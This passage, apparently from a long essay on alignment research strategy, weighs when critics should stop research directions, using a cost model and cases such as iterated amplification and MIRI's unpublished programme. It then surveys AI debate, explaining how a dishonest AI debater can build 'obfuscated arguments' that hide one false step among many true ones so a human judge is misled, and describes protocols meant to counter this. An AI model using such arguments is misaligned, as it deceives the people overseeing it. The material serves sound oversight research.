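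The field can also lose a researcher when a direction is wrongly stopped. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with scientists who narrowly won one. One near miss predicted more than a 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system. Those who stayed later published work with substantially higher impact than the narrow winners did, and the study suggests that this was not only because the weaker applicants had left.

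The study makes it hard to claim that a discouraged researcher will simply return with another idea a month later. It doesn't show that setbacks are good for people, though. Those who stayed wrote better papers, but we don't know what those who left would have discovered, and losing a grant isn't the same as hearing that your idea is hopeless.

Critics can at least make their mistakes easier to reverse by recording their reasons. Suppose a critic in 2024 rejects a direction because no existing model shows the behaviour it is meant to correct. If the critic writes this down, somebody can reopen the question when a model does, whereas people who remember only that a respected critic said no won't know when to look again. Nanda describes a case where this kind of objection would have stopped applying. Anthropic studied a model that could tell when it was being tested, which researchers could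 not have done in the same way a year earlier because models were not capable enough.

### What a policy of early stopping gains

A simple formula shows how the five claims fit together. Suppose a group of researchers who would otherwise pursue every direction to the end asks a critic to review each one before they start. Let p be the chance that a direction is workable. Pursuing it fully costs C, and a working method is worth V. The critic's objections stop a share d of unworkable directions (the detection rate) and a share w of workable ones (the wrong-stop rate). Each review costs k. The chance that somebody reverses a wrong stop is r, and the formula ignores the delay before that happens.

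With probability 1 − p the direction is unworkable. The critic then stops it with probability d and saves C, so the expected saving is (1 − p)dC. With probability p the direction is workable. The critic then stops it with probability w, and with probability 1 − r nobody reverses this. The researchers lose V but save the cost of the work, so they are worse off by V − C. Subtracting the cost of the review gives:

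Gain = (1 − p)dC − pw(1 − r)(V − C) − k

For illustration only, let p = 0.05, d = 0.8, w = 0.2, C = 12 person-months and k = 0.25 person-months, or about a week. All values in the table are in person-months of ordinary research.

| Value if it works (V) | Chance of reversing a wrong stop (r) | Work saved | Value lost | Cost of review | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 9.12 | 2.28 | 0.25 | +6.59 |
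| 2,400 | 0 | 9.12 | 23.88 | 0.25 | −15.01 |
| 2,400 | 0.7 | 9.12 | 7.16 | 0.25 | +1.71 |

The critic is equally accurate in all three rows. If 950 of 1,000 directions are unworkable, it stops 760 of those and 10 of the 50 workable ones, so 760 of its 770 stops, or 98.7%, are correct. But if a working method is worth 2,400 person-months, these stops still lose more than they save, because each wrong stop loses as much as 199 correct stops save, and the critic makes only 76 correct stops for every wrong one.

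Most of the critic's stops are correct simply because most of the directions are bad. A better measure is the wrong-stop rate, the share of good directions that the critic stops, which here is 20%. With V = 2,400 and no reversals, the policy saves more than it loses only if that rate is below about 7.4%. The wrong-stop rate is the hardest number to measure, because wrong stops usually go unnoticed.

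A defender of early stopping has two good replies. One is that proposers overestimate V. Someone with a new idea is likely to think it solves the entire problem, when it may only slightly improve one training method. With the numbers above and no reversals, early stopping produces a net gain whenever V is below about 899 person-months. If the proposer estimates V at 2,400 and the true value is 800, the policy gains 0.99 person-months instead of losing 15.01.

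The other reply is that the formula undervalues the freed months by counting each as one month of ordinary research, when they could go into another direction with the same chance of a huge gain. Suppose there is an endless supply of directions, each with a 5% chance of being worth 2,400 person-months. Without the critic, a researcher gets through one a year, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 2,400 = 120 person-months. With the critic, she gets through about four a year, because most directions end at the review and the average one takes only about 3 months. The critic also stops a fifth of the good directions, which lowers the chance of success for each direction from 5% to 4%, but her expected gain still rises to about 383 person-months a year.

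The argument depends heavily on whether good ideas are scarce. A researcher with many equally promising directions should want a harsh critic, but one who has a single unusual idea and would otherwise do routine work should be much more careful about letting anyone talk her out of it. Steinhardt found that once he got better at ruling things out, his usual bottleneck was coming up with ideas, so stopping even faster would not have helped him much.

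The formula can also overstate how much a critic saves, because it assumes that researchers would otherwise spend 12 months on every doomed direction. Suppose they could instead run a reliable two-week test. A critic who stops an unworkable direction before the test then saves only half a month of work. Even with V = 240, the policy now saves 0.38 person-months, loses 2.28 and uses 0.25 on reviews, for a net loss of 2.15 person-months. The researchers would do better to skip the objection and run the test.

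### Plain verdicts and bare verdicts

People call critics blunt either for stating a verdict plainly, as in "this will not work", or for giving a verdict without saying why it is true or how much it covers. A critic can do either without the other. For example, "I'd maybe worry a little about scaling" gives no reason or scope, but it isn't plain either. It sounds like a detail to deal with later, so the proposer may lose months.

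An objection only has to be plain to save time. Suppose a student wants to train an AI by having people rate videos of its predicted plans. A critic could say, "This won't work for a system much smarter than the raters, because it can find plans that fake the video. More raters won't help. It may be fine for a robot whose whole workspace you can see." This is blunt and takes about fifteen seconds to say. Saying "This is doomed" instead would save about fourteen seconds, which is too little to matter.

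The longer version lets the student check the critic. The readers who nearly sent that email discovered their mistake because they had a specific counterexample, which they could find in the paper. With only a feeling that the paper was wrong, they could have reread it without discovering the mistake. The reason also helps the student choose what to do next. Christiano uses the stories of how existing algorithms fail when he tries to design a new one, which he couldn't do with just a list of algorithms called bad. And a student who hears only "this is doomed" may spend the next few months on another method with the same flaw, as Steinhardt did.

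Stating the scope of an objection also keeps it from ruling out too much. "Sparse autoencoders are worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept you already know about" would have been short and correct, but cutting it to "sparse autoencoders don't work" would have made it false. One critic of an AI safety plan publicly told its author that the strategy as stated was not viable and strongly advised against going ahead. The critic also published the reasoning, so that other people the author consulted could say where they agreed or disagreed. The objection was very plain, but "as stated" left room for a better version of the plan.

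Research on students supports the same conclusion. Wisniewski and colleagues found that the effect of feedback depends substantially on how much information it contains. *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* reports that simply telling people whether they are correct has the weakest effects on learning, while feedback with a lot of information has the strongest. Telling a researcher "This is doomed" is much like telling a student only that an answer is wrong.

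Giving reasons takes time, but judging by the numbers above, a little more time seems worthwhile. Suppose that explaining the objection doubles the work per review to half a person-month and raises the chance of reversing a wrong stop from 0 to 70%. With V = 2,400, the policy then gains 1.46 person-months instead of losing 15.01. An expert who gets a new proposal every day can't write an essay about each one, but could often write one explanation and send it to everybody who makes the same mistake.

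An experienced critic who has a strong feeling that something is wrong but can't say what should still mention it, because the feeling may be right. If the critic says "I have a bad feeling about this and can't tell you why," the proposer can treat that as a reason to look for a flaw. But the critic shouldn't say "this can't work" based only on that feeling.

The fail-fast argument doesn't require a harsh tone. Yeager, Brzustoski and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the cycle of mistrust*, ran experiments in which teachers gave seventh-grade students critical feedback on their essays. Some students also got a message that the teacher had high standards and believed they could meet them. These students were more likely to submit a revision in one experiment and wrote better final drafts in another, with generally stronger effects among African American students than among white students. *Wise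 feedback and trust in higher education* tested a similar message with 94 undergraduates and did not replicate the result, though these students already had strong trust in their instructors and institution. So adding a sentence of encouragement to an objection may help where trust is low, and it doesn't change whether the objection is sound.

Elizabeth asked even less of her friends. She wanted them to play with an idea for five minutes before they tried to destroy it. If the idea is doomed, five minutes is very little time compared with the months the objection will save.

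## What abandoned alignment directions have cost

An early objection can save only what researchers would have gone on to spend. Researchers who pursue an unworkable direction spend time and money, miss the chance to do better work, and may draw in newcomers who lose months of their own. Whatever stays useful after they give up reduces the loss.

These costs overlap. Most of a research group's money usually goes on salaries, so adding a researcher's salary to her year of work counts the same year twice. Estimating the better work she could have done is another way of valuing that year.

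Suppose three researchers work on a direction for two years, which is 72 person-months. They also spend the equivalent of 6 person-months on computing, and two newcomers each spend six months on follow-up projects, bringing the total to 90. If the team leaves behind a dataset that saves other people 30 person-months, the net loss is 60. Even a perfect objection in the first week would have saved only 60, because nobody would have made the dataset. If there were a one in four chance that the researchers would believe the objection, it would save 15 person-months on average.

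Researchers may spend several years on a direction before giving it up because nobody had thought of the objection that would have stopped them, because they never heard it, or because they heard it and disagreed. Blunter critics can't help if nobody has thought of the objection, and if the researchers never heard it, somebody just needed to tell them. Bluntness helps most when they heard a polite version and took it for a small problem. Researchers who understood the objection and rejected it need a better argument, and repeating the objection more forcefully doesn't give them one.

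### Iterated amplification and the translation objection

Christiano's iterated amplification starts with a person who can't answer a hard question alone. She splits it into smaller questions, and copies of an AI model answer those. Developers then train the model to produce by itself the answer that she and the copies reach together. The improved model helps her with harder questions, and the developers repeat the process. They hope the model will become far more capable than she is while still answering as she would want.

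Now suppose she speaks only English and has to translate a French sentence. She can split it into words, but neither she nor the helpers who imitate her know what the words mean. An ordinary neural network can learn to translate by training on vast amounts of text, but that knowledge is spread across millions of internal numbers, and she has no obvious way to break it into questions an English speaker could answer.

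In the comments under *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled that several people had raised translation as a hard case early on. He thought he had seen it in a comment from about 2016, and Christiano remembered discussing it at a workshop, also in 2016. If their dates are right, Christiano heard the objection while the direction was young.

Christiano didn't stop, because he thought the learning itself might happen inside the process. Helpers can call on their own helpers, forming a huge imaginary tree of people answering questions. Two branches could each study half of the French texts and report what they found, and the person at the top could translate using both reports. Christiano saw that keeping such a process aligned would be an ambitious problem, but he thought he could work on it.

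The trained model has to answer without running through the whole tree, so it must either have memorised the reports or recreate them while it answers. Christiano came to think that the reports would be too large to memorise and would take too much computation to recreate. He also came to doubt that very large trees would work even if the model could memorise them, because of a problem researchers found in debate.

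His optimism faded slowly. Until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought the approach needed more fundamental extra ingredients. He thought someone could always have described how it might fail, except perhaps while he was halfway through writing one early post about it.

Christiano gave several reasons why this took so long. He had moved into more applied work in 2016, so his views on theory changed more slowly. He also didn't know exactly what an AI system would have to do to be safe in the worst case, and had to work through many examples to find out. The requirements felt "super obvious" by 2021 but had been murky at the time. He said the problem with very large trees should also have been obvious in advance, but so many things might have been broken that he couldn't give each one the attention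 it deserved.

Critics who object early and often should take that last reason seriously. If a researcher hears twenty objections and only one is fatal, being told which one to look at first helps a great deal.

Christiano stated the problem more generally in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). A model that predicts what Alice will say next may contain a detailed picture of what she is thinking. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. In Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would also provide it. For example, a model trained to predict what happens in a day might also predict what happens in a month. All other information is inaccessible.

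*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines people who have machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of observations of the planets. The model accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead, but the people using it could still know nothing about gravity.

Shah thought *Inaccessible Information* mostly stated the translation objection more clearly and generally, so he asked Christiano what had changed, and how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to make somebody look for a different algorithm. Christiano replied that there are no clean lines between changing an algorithm and switching to a new one, which makes it hard to calculate how much effort was lost. Christiano's next approach, imitative generalization, can still use AI assistants of the kind amplification was meant to produce. If it counts as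 a version of amplification, he never abandoned the direction, and the work since 2016 was part of developing it; if it counts as a replacement, that work was a detour, though much of it could be reused.

A blunter critic in 2016 would probably not have saved Christiano much time. He knew the objection and had a reply to it, and the argument against his reply took time to work out. Even in 2021, he didn't think it was very obvious that the approach couldn't work, or that anyone had written very clean arguments against it. He also said a colleague at OpenAI was never as worried about these problems, partly because the colleague wanted something good enough to work in practice.

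An earlier and clearer public statement might have saved other people more. Christiano started talking to colleagues about the missing ingredients in about 2018, but he described his later posts as largely catching up in public. One post had covered the same kinds of hard cases a year and a half before *Inaccessible Information* (June 2020). In December 2019, Evan Hubinger had just joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. He planned to continue working on inner alignment (making sure a trained model ends up with the goal its developers trained it for) for amplification. MIRI (2019) thought this work might also be useful for other approaches, so much of it might not be wasted if amplification failed. But someone choosing a project that December would have had to wait six months for the clearest account of why the inventor of amplification doubted it.

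### MIRI's unpublished programme

MIRI ran a much more expensive programme and publicly assessed it when it ended. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside agent foundations, its older, more mathematical work on how systems should reason about themselves and the world.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the new directions in *2018 Update* (2018). Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The trained network can perform very well even though nobody understands how it works or what it is aiming at. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to align from the start. It also wanted to understand which parts of thinking could be very transparent, and to build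 software for testing harder alignment problems than anyone had implemented before.

The work grew out of a project that one of them had begun about three years earlier, and by November 2018 they were optimistic. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2020 he wrote that it had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep focusing their main efforts on it.

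MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gives a budget of $2.1 million for 2017 and spending of just over $3.75 million for 2018. Spending rose to around $6 million in 2019 and slightly above $7.4 million in 2020. The four years add up to about $19 million, but this covers the entire organisation, including about $300,000 for finding and renovating an office, the cost of moving staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the research that MIRI did publish. MIRI didn't give a separate figure for the 2017 directions, but it called them its largest focus, so they probably cost several million dollars.

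The research team grew from about 11 people at the end of 2017 to an expected 20 in February 2020. That implies roughly 50 person-years of work by the whole team from 2018 to 2020, only part of which went into the programme.

The programme also drew in newcomers, because MIRI thought it could now use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other safety organisations, which was a benefit even if MIRI's own project was doomed.

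Nobody has shown that the work was doomed, though. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the work. He gave up partly because he expected somebody to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a project moving that slowly could help, and he thought researchers in that position should switch to something with a real chance of being ready in time. If the theory was sound and fixable, stopping may have been a mistake, but the researchers made that decision themselves after several years of trying.

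MIRI found it hard to tell how well the work was going. Its researchers were aiming for what Soares calls deconfusion, which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At the end of 2019 he said that he felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon, but was disappointed by how long they were taking. Feeling less confused was a weak sign of progress, because someone can feel that way every week for years without getting closer to a result.

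MIRI had a better check on its published research. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted how much progress it would make in each of five areas in 2018, then scored what his colleagues had published. The published progress fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in the other two. He had expected MIRI to publish a larger share of its work, so the scores weren't a fair measure of everything it did. MIRI then stopped making these predictions because it couldn't tell how much of its 2019 work it would disclose.

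### Secrecy and outside criticism

By 2018, MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Soares worried that a real insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He also thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about an idea's possible consequences. Researchers reported that their brainstorming went further and wider at closed retreats.

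Elizabeth's complaint about friends who dismiss ideas too early is a good argument for this kind of privacy. But Soares accepted that MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks but to speed up the research considerably overall. The research turned out to be too slow, though it might have been even slower if MIRI had done it in public.

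Outsiders could still object to the general idea, and MIRI knew that many did. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the work. He acknowledged that there were many foolish or doomed ways to attempt it, but he thought MIRI's way had a chance. To change his mind, an outsider would have had to find the step where MIRI's attempt failed, which is very hard without seeing the attempt.

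So MIRI's researchers had heard the broad objection and rejected it, and the detailed one that might have persuaded them may never have existed. They would have learned nothing new from a blunter version of the broad objection. A few trusted critics with full access to the work might have helped more, and MIRI could have given them that access without publishing anything.

Secrecy also limited what other researchers could learn from the abandoned work. As Steinhardt argues, one explanation of a failure can rule out a thousand similar attempts, but it helps only people who can read it. While working on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how a reasoning system can trust a successor that reasons in the same way. In May 2019, MIRI still described his paper on the solution as forthcoming.

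It also isn't clear that stopping earlier would have freed the researchers for better work. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it would scale back the programme and look for approaches with better odds. It was already quite pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen from other people. MIRI later described the next several years as a time of reorienting and exploring different options. MIRI (2024) says it adopted a new strategy in 2023, under which policy and communications were likely to rank above research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough. A critic who persuaded MIRI to stop in 2018 might therefore have saved it two years of work on the programme and started a long search two years sooner. That would still have been worth something, especially if it led MIRI to turn to policy earlier.

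### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found the weakness of sparse autoencoders much sooner because it could run experiments. When the team tested practical uses in 2024, simpler methods were better at detecting known concepts.

Anybody could have asked in January 2024 whether a simpler method would work as well. That question is useful for almost any new technique. But it remained open until somebody ran the comparison, so asking for an early test would have been much better than giving a confident verdict.

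### Two smaller changes of direction

Researchers rarely publish accounts of a few wasted months, but *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* includes one. Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares which projects he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two projects, one to solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) with a system whose workings people can inspect, and the other to understand how neural networks transfer a style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he wasn't actually very excited about either.

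If Kwa had known about Soares's lack of enthusiasm, he could have considered it when choosing the projects, though it didn't prove they were bad. One plain sentence from Soares at the start might have saved months. Their schedule was also awkward, with four hours of conversation a day for one week in about every six. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have been better, though Soares said this would be more taxing for him.

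Around December 2018, Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, turned against what he called the classical decision-theory mindset, which treats learning and decision-making as separate problems. He began to favour theories that start from learning, but kept some of his earlier material. In 2020 he described his new perspective in a post that people could also read as an explanation of logical induction, MIRI's older method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

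The table gives the dates for all five cases. The time between an objection and a change of direction isn't all wasted, since Christiano spent part of it working out why the translation objection was so serious.

| Direction | First objection | Date of change | Time between | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | About 2016, from memory | Early 2018, when Christiano decided it needed fundamental additions | About two years | AI assistants, which imitative generalization can still use |
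| MIRI's 2017 programme | Broad doubts by November 2018; any detailed objection unknown | December 2020 | At least two years after the broad doubts | A solution to the original tiling agents problem and some new researchers; the rest unknown |
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Unknown | Around mid-2024, when the team began testing practical uses | Unknown | A way to suggest unexpected explanations |
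| Kwa's two side projects | Unknown; Soares voiced his lack of excitement after a few months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Demski's classical approach to decision theory | Unknown | Around December 2018 | Unknown | Logical induction, which he reinterpreted |

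## Debate between AI systems and the obfuscated arguments objection

Research on AI debate continued after 2020, when two of the people developing it reported a serious flaw they couldn't fix. Other researchers have been trying to work around the flaw ever since, and their results show fairly clearly how much the objection refuted and what the field would have saved and lost by giving up on debate at the time.

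### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human who couldn't have answered it alone decides which system won. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that lies are harder to defend than the truth and that the systems will therefore learn to be honest.

In the recursive form of debate, one system splits its claim into smaller claims that together support it. The opponent disputes one of them, the first system splits that claim in turn, and they continue until the judge can check the claim that remains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large software change. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function step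 by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the software runs on, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

Debate could greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If each claim splits in two, ten rounds narrow an argument with 1,024 steps to a single step. But the judge never looks at the other 1,023, so the verdict depends on the opponent's choices. If one step is wrong, the opponent has to pick the half that contains it in all ten rounds for the judge to see it.

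The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited time could reach the right verdict on a wide range of problems, including some that nobody could solve directly in a reasonable time. However, the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater had to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real AI system can do.

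### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. So the debater splits its claim into eight smaller ones: there is no factor from 2 to 12, none from 13 to 23, and so on through the range 79 to 89.

The opponent can tell that the original claim is false without knowing a factor. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. This test doesn't show which range contains a factor, so the opponent has to guess, with a 1 in 8 chance of being right. If it guesses correctly, the dishonest debater splits that range into 11 claims about single numbers, and the opponent has to guess again. Its chance of reaching the one false claim, that 83 doesn't divide 8,051, is 1/8 × 1/11 = 1/88. The other 87 times out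 of 88, the judge checks a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

A computer can easily try all 88 numbers. But in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* made the same point with RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors. *Debate update* used the term "obfuscated argument" for this kind of case, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few of the many steps are flawed.

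The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, because honest arguments can be long too. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so checking some of the steps may not tell the two apart. A judge who tried 20 of the 88 possible factors at random would have a 77% chance of missing the one that matters.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think that prime numbers would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that the test for primes is much easier to check than a search for factors, so the judge should trust the test. They were more worried about arguments where the difference is harder to explain, and they described how to construct them. To defend a false conclusion, the debater picks a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then claims that the statement is true and that it implies the conclusion.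 Exactly one of these claims is false, because a true statement can't imply a false conclusion. The debater doesn't need to know which one, and can split both claims the same way. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

### What the human debates found

The objection came out of experiments with people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways that people could get correct answers from experts in a subject they didn't know. The later debates were about physics questions. Many of the judges the team recruited through Positly, an online service for finding research participants, judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. To get careful judges who still needed help with the physics, the team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning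 test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the team fixed most of them. When debaters were evasive, the team made them state explicit claims and objections. When debaters used vague words and decided later what they had meant, the team introduced cross-examination. In a debate between AIs, a debater could question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement, and show the judge any contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

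The team couldn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. Honest arguments weren't easy to judge either. Some already had about 30 claims when the debaters had written out less than half of the argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

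This is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but it doesn't show how often an AI trained to win debates would do so. Barnes and Christiano published examples rather than a success rate. When a commenter asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, the reply was "Not systematically".

Irving and others had raised the general problem several years before, that the best strategy for an honest debater might take too much computing power. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. A critic in 2018 could have correctly objected that real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, but nobody would have known whether the problem was common or rare.

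Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could still trust arguments that are small enough to check, or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each answer through debate. In April 2021, Barnes discussed on AXRP how imitative generalization might be combined with debate for this purpose.

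### The prover-estimator protocol

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a debater write out the whole argument to stop it from hiding a flaw. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But the argument has to be short enough to write out, so the method loses most of the appeal of recursive debate.

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps the splitting. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

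1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
4. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each smaller claim from the estimator's probabilities and works out what the results imply for the larger claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong.
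5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the human's answer takes the place of the computer's draw.

The prover's reward in each round is s × a × (o − p), where s is the stake and p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true. The value of a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The value of o is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late can make up for its earlier losses.

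Suppose the prover claims that 8,051 is prime, and the judge can check a range of numbers at once, so the claim only needs to be split once, into eight ranges. The estimator knows from the remainder test that the number isn't prime and gives the claim a probability of 0. It then predicts that exactly one of the eight ranges contains a factor, so each range has a 7/8 chance of containing none. This is consistent with its first estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the split. The prover now picks a range and claims that 7/8 is too low. If the prover can't tell where the factor is, it has a 7/8 chance of gaining 1/8 of the stake and a 1/8 chance of losing 7/8 of it, so its average gain is 0. In the old version of debate, the same prover would have won seven times out of eight.

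Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar general result. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only limited extra computing power and limits the prover's average gain from lying to nearly zero. They also prove that an honest prover can guarantee a certain minimum reward if it can answer the smaller claims and its argument is stable. So if training works as intended, the prover should learn to answer nearly all questions correctly.

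It is less certain that training will work. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The limit on the estimator's size also grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims, q. It contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and about 134 million for eight.

The 2025 version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-wrote the corrected paper of July 2026. Researchers should check a repair as carefully as an objection before accepting it.

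### What stability requires

A split is stable if small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the larger one. More exactly, suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if the larger claim then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to change the majority. If each favourable study had a 25% chance of being wrong, and the errors were correlated so that exactly a quarter were wrong every time, the majority would always change. Dividing the probability that the majority changes, 1, by each study's chance of being wrong, 0.25, gives ρ = 4. This value is the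 same for 60 studies as for 6,000.

The argument about prime numbers is much more fragile because a factor in any one range is enough to refute it. The conclusion could always be wrong even if each of the eight ranges had only a 1/8 chance of containing a factor, so ρ is 8. With a million ranges, ρ would be a million.

Honest provers have the same problem. The number 8,053 is prime, but a prover's argument for this using eight ranges is just as fragile as the false one about 8,051. A dishonest estimator can doubt each range slightly and reject the conclusion. The prover can gain 1/8 of the final stake by pointing out that the estimator was too doubtful about one of the eight ranges, but with a million ranges it would gain only a millionth, which is far too little to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true claims because it can't distinguish true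 arguments from false ones when they are this fragile.

### The exchange between Barnes and Irving

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol. She was very impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading.

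Irving agreed and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She also wanted experimenters to ask whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

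Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving, asked Barnes why she didn't think the result was a bigger advance. She explained that she had always thought the problem was to accept honest arguments, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

Barnes also observed that the stability condition seemed to exclude any proof in which every step has to be correct. She thought the size of an argument mattered too, and that a very stable argument could be larger. Irving added that the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims. Otherwise, mathematicians could rewrite almost any problem to have plenty of independent evidence, but in terms no debater could work with.

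So Barnes and Irving hardly disagreed on the main point. Unlike the old recursive debate, the protocol stops dishonest provers from benefiting when nobody can find the flaw in their argument, but it leaves out many of the honest arguments Barnes wanted to save.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving worked on the protocol, calls all existing debate protocols "insufficient in at least some way". UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a question before gathering evidence, and if the interpretation is wrong, no amount of evidence will help. People may also find it hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset are no better than one. Even so, UK AISI counts debate among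 the most promising ways to oversee highly advanced AI.

### Theory and experiments in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The first debater splits its claim into smaller ones. The opponent can win by showing that the split is too fragile, or it can choose a smaller claim to dispute. It chooses at random, favouring claims whose errors would matter most. If a claim is false, the protocol catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim.

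Suppose the debaters split each claim into 99 smaller ones, three times in a row, and ρ is 4 each time. The full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate, and would very likely catch one if the debate were repeated a few hundred times. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

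Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. If every available split has a stability of at least ρ, a reliable protocol needs roughly ρ^d questions. For an argument like the one about prime numbers, this means checking nearly everything. They suggest that doing better will require further assumptions about how people judge.

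Other theoretical work is less relevant to obfuscation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge may need to read very little of a debate. For a calculation with about a million steps, 23 bits are enough. But the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, the assumption Barnes and Christiano had challenged.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a different weakness, judges' mistakes. They construct problems where debaters that learn from a perfect judge need to make only a fixed number of mistakes, but each wrong verdict can cause several more. A small share of wrong verdicts can therefore do a lot of damage, even without obfuscated arguments.

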